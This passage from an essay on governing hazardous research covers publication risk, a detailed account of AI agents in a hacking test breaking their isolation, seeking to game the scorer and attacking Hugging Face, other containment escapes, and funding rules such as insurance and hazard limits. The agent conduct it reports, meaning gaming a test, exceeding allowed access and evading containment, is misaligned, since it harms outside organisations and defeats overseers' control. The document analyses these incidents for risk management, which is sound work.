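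The case against publication is strongest for methods that give whoever holds a model precise control over it. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique makes misuse more likely, and that some researchers look for ways to prevent an AI takeover that do not provide such precise control. An assessment takes little effort, but it has to be done before publication to be of much use, because anyone who reads a warning in a published paper can also read the method. Another weakness is that researchers would be judging their own work.

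A warning can also be hazardous. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and some of its findings may help people build more capable models. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* cautions that someone who discovers how to use a technique to advance capabilities rapidly should not assume that a public post is the best way to tell colleagues. So far, interpretability seems to have contributed little to capabilities, which weakens the case for keeping all of it secret. Researchers can share most findings and withhold the occasional one that would clearly speed up development.

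Published text can also affect AI systems directly, because developers train models on it. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that models trained on descriptions of misaligned AI become more misaligned. If so, a paper that describes in detail how a model might deceive its developers could make deception slightly more likely. But the study also found that adding suitable synthetic text to the training data improves alignment, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Developers who can choose their training data therefore do not need every researcher to withhold such details.

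Some of the tightest publication restrictions protect companies. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Citing intellectual property, it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had contained more than 100. In return, METR could describe the terms of the agreement and state whether anything important was missing. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

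A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called these terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The public learned far more from the report than it otherwise would have, but as long as investigators need an invitation, the companies with the most to hide will probably be the subject of the fewest reports.

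### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone on a piece of target software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given these tasks. The agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

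About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce answers that would probably have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, while at least one declined.

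OpenAI's test was meant to measure a dangerous ability under controlled conditions, but it caused a real intrusion. Cancelling such tests would not remove the danger, because companies would then release agents without knowing what they could do. METR found that the agents in the accident achieved things together that they could not have achieved separately, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. Tests of single agents would have missed this.

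METR's account also has limits. Two METR investigators and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too long for people to read in full, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

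### Other accidents in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was one of several such cases. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Incidents involving models from Meta and Google also occurred in tests run by the contractor Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute carried out 122 test runs with safeguards removed and reported unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of them.

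According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent further escapes. Most laboratory escapes, such as those of viruses, happen because people or equipment fail, but an AI agent can also search for gaps in its containment. More capable agents may be better at finding these gaps, so a record of safe tests with older models is weak evidence that newer ones will be safe.

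### What the counts show about frequency

The institute's figures are the easiest to interpret because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 4% and 15%. At 8.2%, a test of ten runs has a 57% chance of at least one unsanctioned action, so anyone running such a test should expect agents to try things they were not asked to do. The figure does not measure how often this would happen with safeguards in place, or how often the action would do damage.

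The Hugging Face numbers are harder to use. Seven hundred agents out of tens of thousands took part, which is at most a few per cent, but for estimating how often a test goes wrong, the whole episode counts as one accident rather than 700. Most of the agents joined because others had already organised the attack, and there might have been no attack if the first message board had never appeared.

One accident provides very little information. Even if accidents are independent, one accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. To estimate a rate, a funder would also need to know how many comparable tests the companies had run without incident, and the companies have not published that number. The two cases at Irregular may not be independent, because they could reflect a weakness in one contractor's set-up.

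Some accidents may be missing from the count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search companies' training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. Without that access, the public record contains only what companies noticed and chose to disclose, or what their victims reported. A rise in disclosures could reflect more dangerous tests or more honest companies.

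### Whether smaller tests are safer

For most tests, the risk is probably proportional to the number of runs, just as the risk of working with a virus is proportional to the hours worked. Splitting the same runs among more projects therefore changes the total risk little. The Hugging Face attack suggests an exception, because the agents were more dangerous together.

Suppose the hazard is proportional to the number of pairs of agents that could cooperate. A test with 10,000 agents has about 50 million pairs. Ten tests with 1,000 agents each have about five million in total, so splitting the work cuts the hazard to a tenth. In the earlier rule, λ would be 2. This is a rare case in which splitting a hazardous project makes it safer even if a successful attack would do just as much harm.

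The benefit depends on the projects actually being separate, though. OpenAI intended each of its agents to be isolated, but they still reached one another through a shared system. Ten projects that use the same contractor and computer systems may amount to one large test.

### Why the counts are a poor guide to the tail

A count of breaches shows how often agents escaped, but not how much harm an escape could do. Even if a tenth of such accidents were severe, there would be a 53% chance that six of them would include no severe ones. Six accidents with no severe ones are therefore reasonable evidence only against the possibility that more than about 39% are severe, a rate a funder would already have considered far too high.

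Knowing the loss from each accident would not help much. The usual estimate of a tail index from k large losses has a standard error of about the index divided by √k. With six losses and an estimate of 1, the plausible range is about 0.2 to 1.8, which includes both an extremely heavy tail and one with a finite mean. Narrowing that range to 0.8 to 1.2 would take about 100 losses from the same distribution.

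AI developers are unlikely to produce 100 comparable losses, because the systems change too quickly. An agent that can break into one company today may be followed by one that can break into many at once. Defences will improve too, so the tail could become heavier or lighter. The public record also has no equivalent of the historical epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb used to study the tail for pathogens.

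One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. That is a personal judgement about what more capable agents will do, and six accidents can neither confirm nor refute it. A funder deciding whether to pay for another test has better evidence about the agents in that test and what they can access. An agent confined to an isolated, disposable computer can do little damage, but one with access to the live internet may do far more harm than a funder would expect from the test's budget.

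## Rules a funder can use

Funders have to approve or refuse projects even when nobody can estimate the possible harm well. Farquhar and colleagues propose that independent experts estimate each hazardous project's expected harm in money, so that funders can count it as part of the grant's cost.

Suppose a laboratory asks for $2 million for work with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, so reviewers should treat the proposal as a $3 million project and compare it with other ways to spend $3 million. If $200,000 of extra equipment would halve the risk, the full cost falls to $2.7 million, which gives the laboratory a reason to ask for the equipment.

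The charge covers only the risk because the benefits of research are too uncertain to price. Grant committees already compare projects whose benefits are vague, and Farquhar and colleagues leave judging the benefits to them. Few applicants or reviewers are trained in risk assessment, so specialists would estimate the harm.

The charge has to depend on the hazard, not the size of the grant. Suppose every project of a certain kind has an expected harm of $1 million, regardless of its budget. Including expected harm, one $10 million project then costs $11 million, and ten $1 million projects cost $20 million. A flat charge of 10% of each grant would total $1 million in both cases, even though splitting the budget raises the expected harm from $1 million to $10 million.

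### Compulsory liability insurance

Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to set the price. In the first, laboratories are legally liable for any damage their accidents cause and must insure against it. The premium becomes part of the grant. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, and they can offer lower premiums to laboratories with better equipment.

For this to work, laboratories must be liable even when nobody can prove negligence, a rule known as *strict liability*. After the Pirbright outbreak, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent.

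Liability without insurance has little effect on an institution that is too poor to pay for the damage. Suppose a university with $1 billion in assets runs a laboratory with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the university can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $100,000 a year on prevention, although spending up to $10 million would be worthwhile. Economists call such an institution *judgment-proof*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that many universities insure themselves, so their financial planners may never look closely at the liability from a particular line of research.

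Voluntary insurance would probably miss some of the riskiest laboratories. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, cites evidence that overconfident people tend to go without insurance while anxious people buy it.

The study also argues that insurers plan well for rare disasters, partly because regulators make them. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. But this is a Value-at-Risk rule, which can leave out very rare events. An insurer with no other business could sell up to 50 independent policies, each against a 1 in 10,000 disaster, and the chance of at least one claim would stay below 0.5%. Taken literally, the rule would not require the insurer to hold any capital against those claims.

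Insurance can also make laboratories careless, since someone else pays for their accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making the laboratory pay part of each loss. They also worry that laboratories will hide near misses if reporting one raises their premiums, so they consider forbidding such increases. That would remove the penalty for reporting, but insurers could then no longer use some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous when they set premiums.

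### Caps on liability

No insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect governments to cap liability at a fixed sum for the whole industry and to regulate the most extreme risks directly.

Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the Price-Anderson Act, which the United States passed in 1957 because insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations. Operators are strictly liable and must buy as much insurance as the market offers. Under the version in force when the paper was written, they also had to contribute jointly to more than $10 billion of further costs. But they did not have to set this money aside, so a large accident could leave the industry with a bill it could not pay.

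The heavier the tail of losses, the more a cap on liability makes a laboratory's premium understate the harm it can be expected to cause. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution, the worst possible loss is a million times the smallest, and liability stops at 10,000 times the smallest. With a tail index of 1.5, the insurer still covers more than 99% of the expected harm. With a heavier tail, at an index of 0.5, it covers only 10%.

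One way to raise the cap is to sell *catastrophe bonds*. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. Farquhar and colleagues think such bonds might be safer than Price-Anderson's promises of later payment. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests combining catastrophe bonds with a not-for-profit insurer that the AI companies would own jointly. If a company still could not pay for all the harm it caused, the rest of the industry would have to pay the remainder. This would compensate more victims, but careful companies would have to pay for harm caused by careless ones.

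### A charge set by a central body

In the second route, a public body would estimate the risk and collect the charge itself. It would convert deaths into money using the standard values that governments apply to road safety and similar decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose giving the revenue to the agencies that would respond to a disaster, such as public health departments.

A central body can charge for the risk of misuse before anything happens, so this approach can cover harms that no court could blame on anyone. If terrorists use a method from a published paper, it may take years to establish whether the researchers are liable, and insurers may be unwilling to cover such a claim.

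It also faces more political pressure than an insurer, and it loses nothing if its estimates are wrong. If only some countries impose the charge, hazardous work may move to the others. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be limited because many researchers want to stay at leading laboratories. They also suggest that journals could require proof of insurance for certain papers.

Either route would make research more expensive. The public now bears most of the risk without compensation, which is a hidden subsidy to hazardous work. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments could raise research budgets to cover the added cost, so that the total amount of science would stay about the same but more of it would be safe.

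### Why the price is unstable

If harm has an infinite mean, no premium is high enough. A ceiling on harm makes the premium finite, but small differences in the tail index can still change it greatly. Chen and Wang report indices from 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber incidents. If the worst loss is a million times the smallest, the average loss is about 630 times the smallest at an index of 0.6 and about 210 times at 0.7, so uncertainty within that range alone can change the premium threefold.

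An insurer that bases its premiums on past claims will usually charge too little until the first enormous claim, which may bankrupt it.

The probability of an accident is at least as hard to agree on. If each death counts as $10 million, Klotz's estimate of 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year gives a charge of $160 million a year. Fouchier's estimate of the chance of an outbreak, with the same death toll per outbreak, gives about $27,000. A price is still useful when all the credible estimates lead to the same decision. Otherwise, the funder has to decide which estimate to believe, just as she would without a price.

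### Why insurers may refuse to pool the risk

Insurers normally protect themselves against large claims by sharing them with other insurers. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) explains why this sharing can fail even when the market as a whole has enough money. It can fail when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, so that none can lose more than its capital.

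The earlier model of triggering events shows how. Suppose each of n insurers has covered one laboratory, which has a 1% chance of an accident. Losses have a tail index of 0.5 and a ceiling of 20,000, and an insurer fails if it has to pay more than 100. If the insurers pool their policies, each pays an equal share of every claim:

| Insurers in the pool | Chance that a given insurer fails |
|---|---|
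| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 1% |
| 300 | about 0.05% |
| 1,000 | less than one in a million |

A pool of ten makes each insurer three times as likely to fail, and all ten fail together. Pooling becomes safer only with more than 200 insurers, because each can then pay its share of the largest possible claim. An insurer that expects only a few others to join is better off staying out. If all insurers expect this, the pool never forms, even though a pool of 1,000 would be very safe.

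Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could coordinate the insurers. A government could, for example, require them all to join a pool at once. A pool for research alone would probably still be too small, since only about 40 US groups could do the disputed virus work. It might also have to cover unrelated catastrophes, such as earthquakes.

If losses have no ceiling and an infinite mean, even a very large pool does not help. Chen and colleagues modelled a market in which firms with such losses can pay one another to take them. Chen and Wang explain that the firms may swap whole losses, but none gains by sharing them. Outsiders who tolerate more risk may agree to take on losses, but each also takes at most one. For a laboratory accident, the most plausible outsider is a government.

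A more sophisticated formula for dividing the claims may not solve the problem either. Miao and colleagues studied a rule under which each member pays its own expected loss, given the total loss. If all members have the same exposure and their losses are independent with the same distribution, this rule splits the total equally, so the penalty for sharing infinite-mean Pareto losses remains.

### A limit on the total hazard

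A funder who cannot put a value on the worst outcomes can limit their probability instead. She estimates each project's hazard and chooses projects whose hazards add up to no more than a limit Q.

Suppose she sets Q at 0.5% and receives three proposals:

| Project | Benefit | Hazard | Benefit per percentage point of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0.2% | 30 |
| C | 3 | 0.05% | 60 |

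Project A has the largest benefit, but its hazard is twice the limit, so she has to refuse it. She can fund B and C, which together have a benefit of 9 and a hazard of 0.25%. The other 0.25% is available for later proposals.

A funder can add up the projects' separate chances of severe harm without underestimating the chance of at least one severe harm, however the projects depend on one another. Shared causes of harm make the true chance lower than the sum, although several projects may then cause harm together.

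A separate limit on each project would be much weaker. If the foundation accepts any project with a hazard below 0.5%, it could fund 100 independent projects at 0.4% each and have a 33% chance of at least one severe harm. An applicant could also split project A into five parts with a hazard of 0.2% each, and all five would pass, although they would still count as 1% under a limit on the total.

The limit also needs a time period. A foundation that allows itself a 0.5% chance of causing severe harm every year has a 9.5% chance of causing it within 20 years. If ten foundations each use their own limit, the public may face ten times the risk that any one of them intended.

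A fixed limit can lead to odd choices because hazard doesn't affect the choice until the total reaches Q. If the funder raises Q to 1%, she gets the largest benefit, 10, by funding project A alone. She would then give up B and C and accept four times the hazard for one more unit of benefit. Ranking projects by benefit per unit of hazard and working down the list is usually better, and would again select C and B. A charge on hazard has a similar effect. Any charge between 10 and 30 units of benefit per percentage point would exclude A and accept the other two.

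Accident data can't determine Q, because Q expresses how much risk the funder thinks she may impose on other people. Under Q, an accident just above the threshold also counts the same as one that ends civilisation, so she still has to compare expected benefit and harm where she can.

### Errors in small hazards

The estimates in the total may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and these errors do not cancel out. If each true hazard is equally likely to be ten times its estimate or a tenth of it, the average hazard is about five times the estimate. Projects B and C would then have an expected total hazard of about 1.3% instead of 0.25%, well above the 0.5% limit. The funder should therefore add up average hazards, which include the unlikely high values, rather than her most typical guesses.

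Overlooked dangers matter most for projects that seem very safe. Suppose project C's estimated hazard is 0.05%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis missed a route to harm and the true hazard is 2%. C's expected hazard is then about 0.15%.

Selecting projects by their estimated hazard makes the problem worse. Suppose half of all proposals have a hazard of 0.1% and half have a hazard of 1%, and assessors confuse the two 10% of the time. If the funder accepts only proposals assessed at 0.1%, a tenth of them will have a hazard of 1%. The average hazard of the accepted projects is then 0.19%, almost twice the estimated 0.1%.

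Funders can correct such mistakes only slowly through experience. A hundred projects have an 82% chance of causing no severe harm if each has a hazard of 0.2%, and a 37% chance if each has a hazard of 1%. A clean record over 100 projects therefore only slightly favours the lower figure. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer an uncertain number to an unstated one, because other people can see and dispute a stated number.

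### Making each project safer

A funder can also reduce the total hazard by making each project safer. When hazards are small, halving the hazard of every project reduces the chance of severe harm by practically the same amount as halving the number of projects, but it keeps all the research.

Safety costs money, of course. Suppose a foundation can afford 100 projects with a hazard of 0.1% each. If measures that halve the hazard add 25% to the cost of a project, the same budget pays for 80 safer ones:

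| Choice | Chance of at least one severe harm | Benefit if benefits add up | Benefit with square-root growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary projects | 9.5% | 100 | 10 |
| 50 ordinary projects | 4.9% | 50 | 7.1 |
| 80 safer projects | 3.9% | 80 | 8.9 |

The safer projects are better than the smaller portfolio on both counts. Even if the measures doubled each project's cost, the foundation could fund 50 projects, with half the hazard of 50 ordinary ones.

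With a heavy tail, preventing accidents helps more than making them smaller. Halving the number of accidents halves the chance of severe harm, but at a tail index of 0.5, halving their size reduces that chance by only 29%.

Doing the same work at fewer, better-equipped sites can also reduce the total risk. Suppose ten laboratories each carry a risk of 0.1%, half of it from the hours worked and half from keeping the virus on site. Moving all the work to one laboratory reduces the total from 1% to 0.55%. If the savings pay for equipment that halves the risk per hour, the total falls to 0.3%. However, the funder gives up some variety of approach, and one failure could now stop all the work.

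Restricted release is the equivalent of containment for hazardous publication. Researchers give dangerous details only to people who need them. Funders have to agree on this before the work starts, because journals are a weak safeguard. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, none of which reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, offers institutions a structured process for deciding what to disclose. But any recipient could leak the details. If 20 groups receive a method and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that it gets out is 33%.

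### What funders now require

Several funders of biological research have begun to review these risks before they award grants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, organises a voluntary pledge for funders called the *Bio Funders Compact* (2024). Signatories agree to put someone in charge of biosafety and biosecurity reviews, review proposals before funding them, check afterwards whether researchers follow good practice, and share what they learn. NTI reports that the founding signatories were Sentinel Bio, the Global Health Security Fund and CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development.

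NTI (2026) published guidance in January 2026 on how to carry out the reviews. A quick screening identifies proposals that might be dangerous, and only those receive a detailed assessment. The funder then asks for measures to reduce any risk it finds. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders on Assessing Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), the reviews should cover only proposals that have already shown high scientific value. This saves work, but a committee that has just praised a proposal may be more reluctant to reject it.

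Good screening can greatly reduce the chance of severe harm if most of the hazard comes from a few projects. Suppose 20 proposals out of 1,000 have a hazard of 1% each and the rest have none. Funding all of them gives an 18% chance of at least one severe harm. If the review stops 18 of the 20, the chance falls to 2%.

CEPI has also published its first biosecurity policy, which Shallcross and Hebbeler describe in *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*. Researchers funded by CEPI must assess whether their work could produce viruses with greater epidemic or pandemic potential. They must also prepare for emergencies, protect sensitive data and buy synthetic DNA responsibly. CEPI planned to add the policy to its code for partner organisations in mid-2026. UKRI, Britain's national research funder, announced in *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* that its application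 form would include a new question from early 2026 to help applicants meet its expectations on responsible research.

These measures mainly lower the hazard of individual projects. None of the five commitments in the Compact limits the combined hazard of a funder's grants. CEPI wants the benefits of the research it supports to always outweigh the risks, which requires the comparison that Gryphon could not quantify. A foundation could follow all this guidance and still take on too much risk by approving many fairly safe projects.

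### Paying for results afterwards

Some donors prefer to reward projects after they turn out well. In an *impact market*, investors pay for a charitable project and receive certificates for its results. If the project succeeds, a foundation buys the certificates. The foundation doesn't have to predict which projects will work, and investors have a reason to look for good ones.

But if a project does harm, its certificates are worth nothing. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that this rewards risky projects even when everyone expects them to do more harm than good. Investors profit from good outcomes and lose no more from a catastrophe than from an ordinary failure.

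*Impact Markets* gives the example of a malaria project that costs $1 million. In the simplest version, the project has a 75% chance of producing $5 million in benefits and a 25% chance of causing $100 million in harm instead. Investors expect to receive 75% of $5 million, or $3.75 million, for an average profit of $2.75 million. The public can expect a net loss of $21.25 million, before counting the cost of the project. The investors' calculation would be the same if the possible harm were $100 billion.

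Diversification makes such projects even more attractive to investors. An investor who puts $1 million into each of ten independent projects of this kind loses money only if fewer than two succeed, and the chance of that is about 3 in 100,000. The chance that at least one of the ten does $100 million of harm is 94%.

A harmful project can get an ordinary grant if one funder is too optimistic, but that funder must at least believe the project is worthwhile. In an impact market, investors need only expect that some future buyer will pay if the project happens to succeed. Careful buyers cannot prevent this by refusing to buy, because the price depends on whoever is willing to pay most.

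### Remedies for harmful incentives

One remedy is for buyers to pay no more than a project's expected value before it started. The malaria project had a negative expected value, so even a success would earn nothing, and investors would avoid it. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* doubts that every buyer would follow such a rule. Hindsight also makes a lucky gamble look more sensible than it was. The foundation would again have to judge each project's likely effects, the work it wanted investors to take over.

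Commenters on the article suggested that investors should put down a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm. In the malaria example, a deposit of $11 million would reduce the investors' expected profit to zero. Deposits become impractical for rare disasters. If a project had a 0.1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm and otherwise brought $5 million in benefits, discouraging a $1 million investment would take a deposit of about $4 billion. Few investors could provide that much, so most are judgment-proof in the same way as universities.

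Another suggestion was compulsory insurance that pays for the whole harm, with a trusted panel deciding afterwards how large it was. Investors would have to buy the policy before the project began. A fair premium for the malaria project would be $25 million, far more than they could hope to earn. The scheme also depends on insurers, who may not be willing to cover heavy-tailed harm.

Betting against harmful projects would not work. Suppose a certificate has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worth nothing. Its fair price is $100,000, even if the other possible outcomes include a catastrophe. Anyone who bets that the price is too high because the project is dangerous should expect to lose money.

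A team that was setting up an impact market replied that prize contests have the same weakness and do not routinely cause catastrophes. The team added that anyone with money can already reward dangerous work, whereas the team could inspect certificates and remove projects that looked harmful. The critics answered that other people's ability to do harm does not justify building another way to do it. The safety record of prize contests is also weak evidence about hazardous research, because most prizes reward work that could never have caused a disaster.

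Another commenter pointed out that ordinary start-ups also let investors profit from success without paying for all the harm the start-ups cause. Someone replied that a start-up usually grows if it does well and stops if it does badly, and that people it harms can sue. Paying afterwards is therefore safest for work that causes only small, visible harm before someone can stop it. A funder who wants to reward results in virus research would still need to approve each experiment beforehand, because refusing to buy the certificate would not contain an outbreak.
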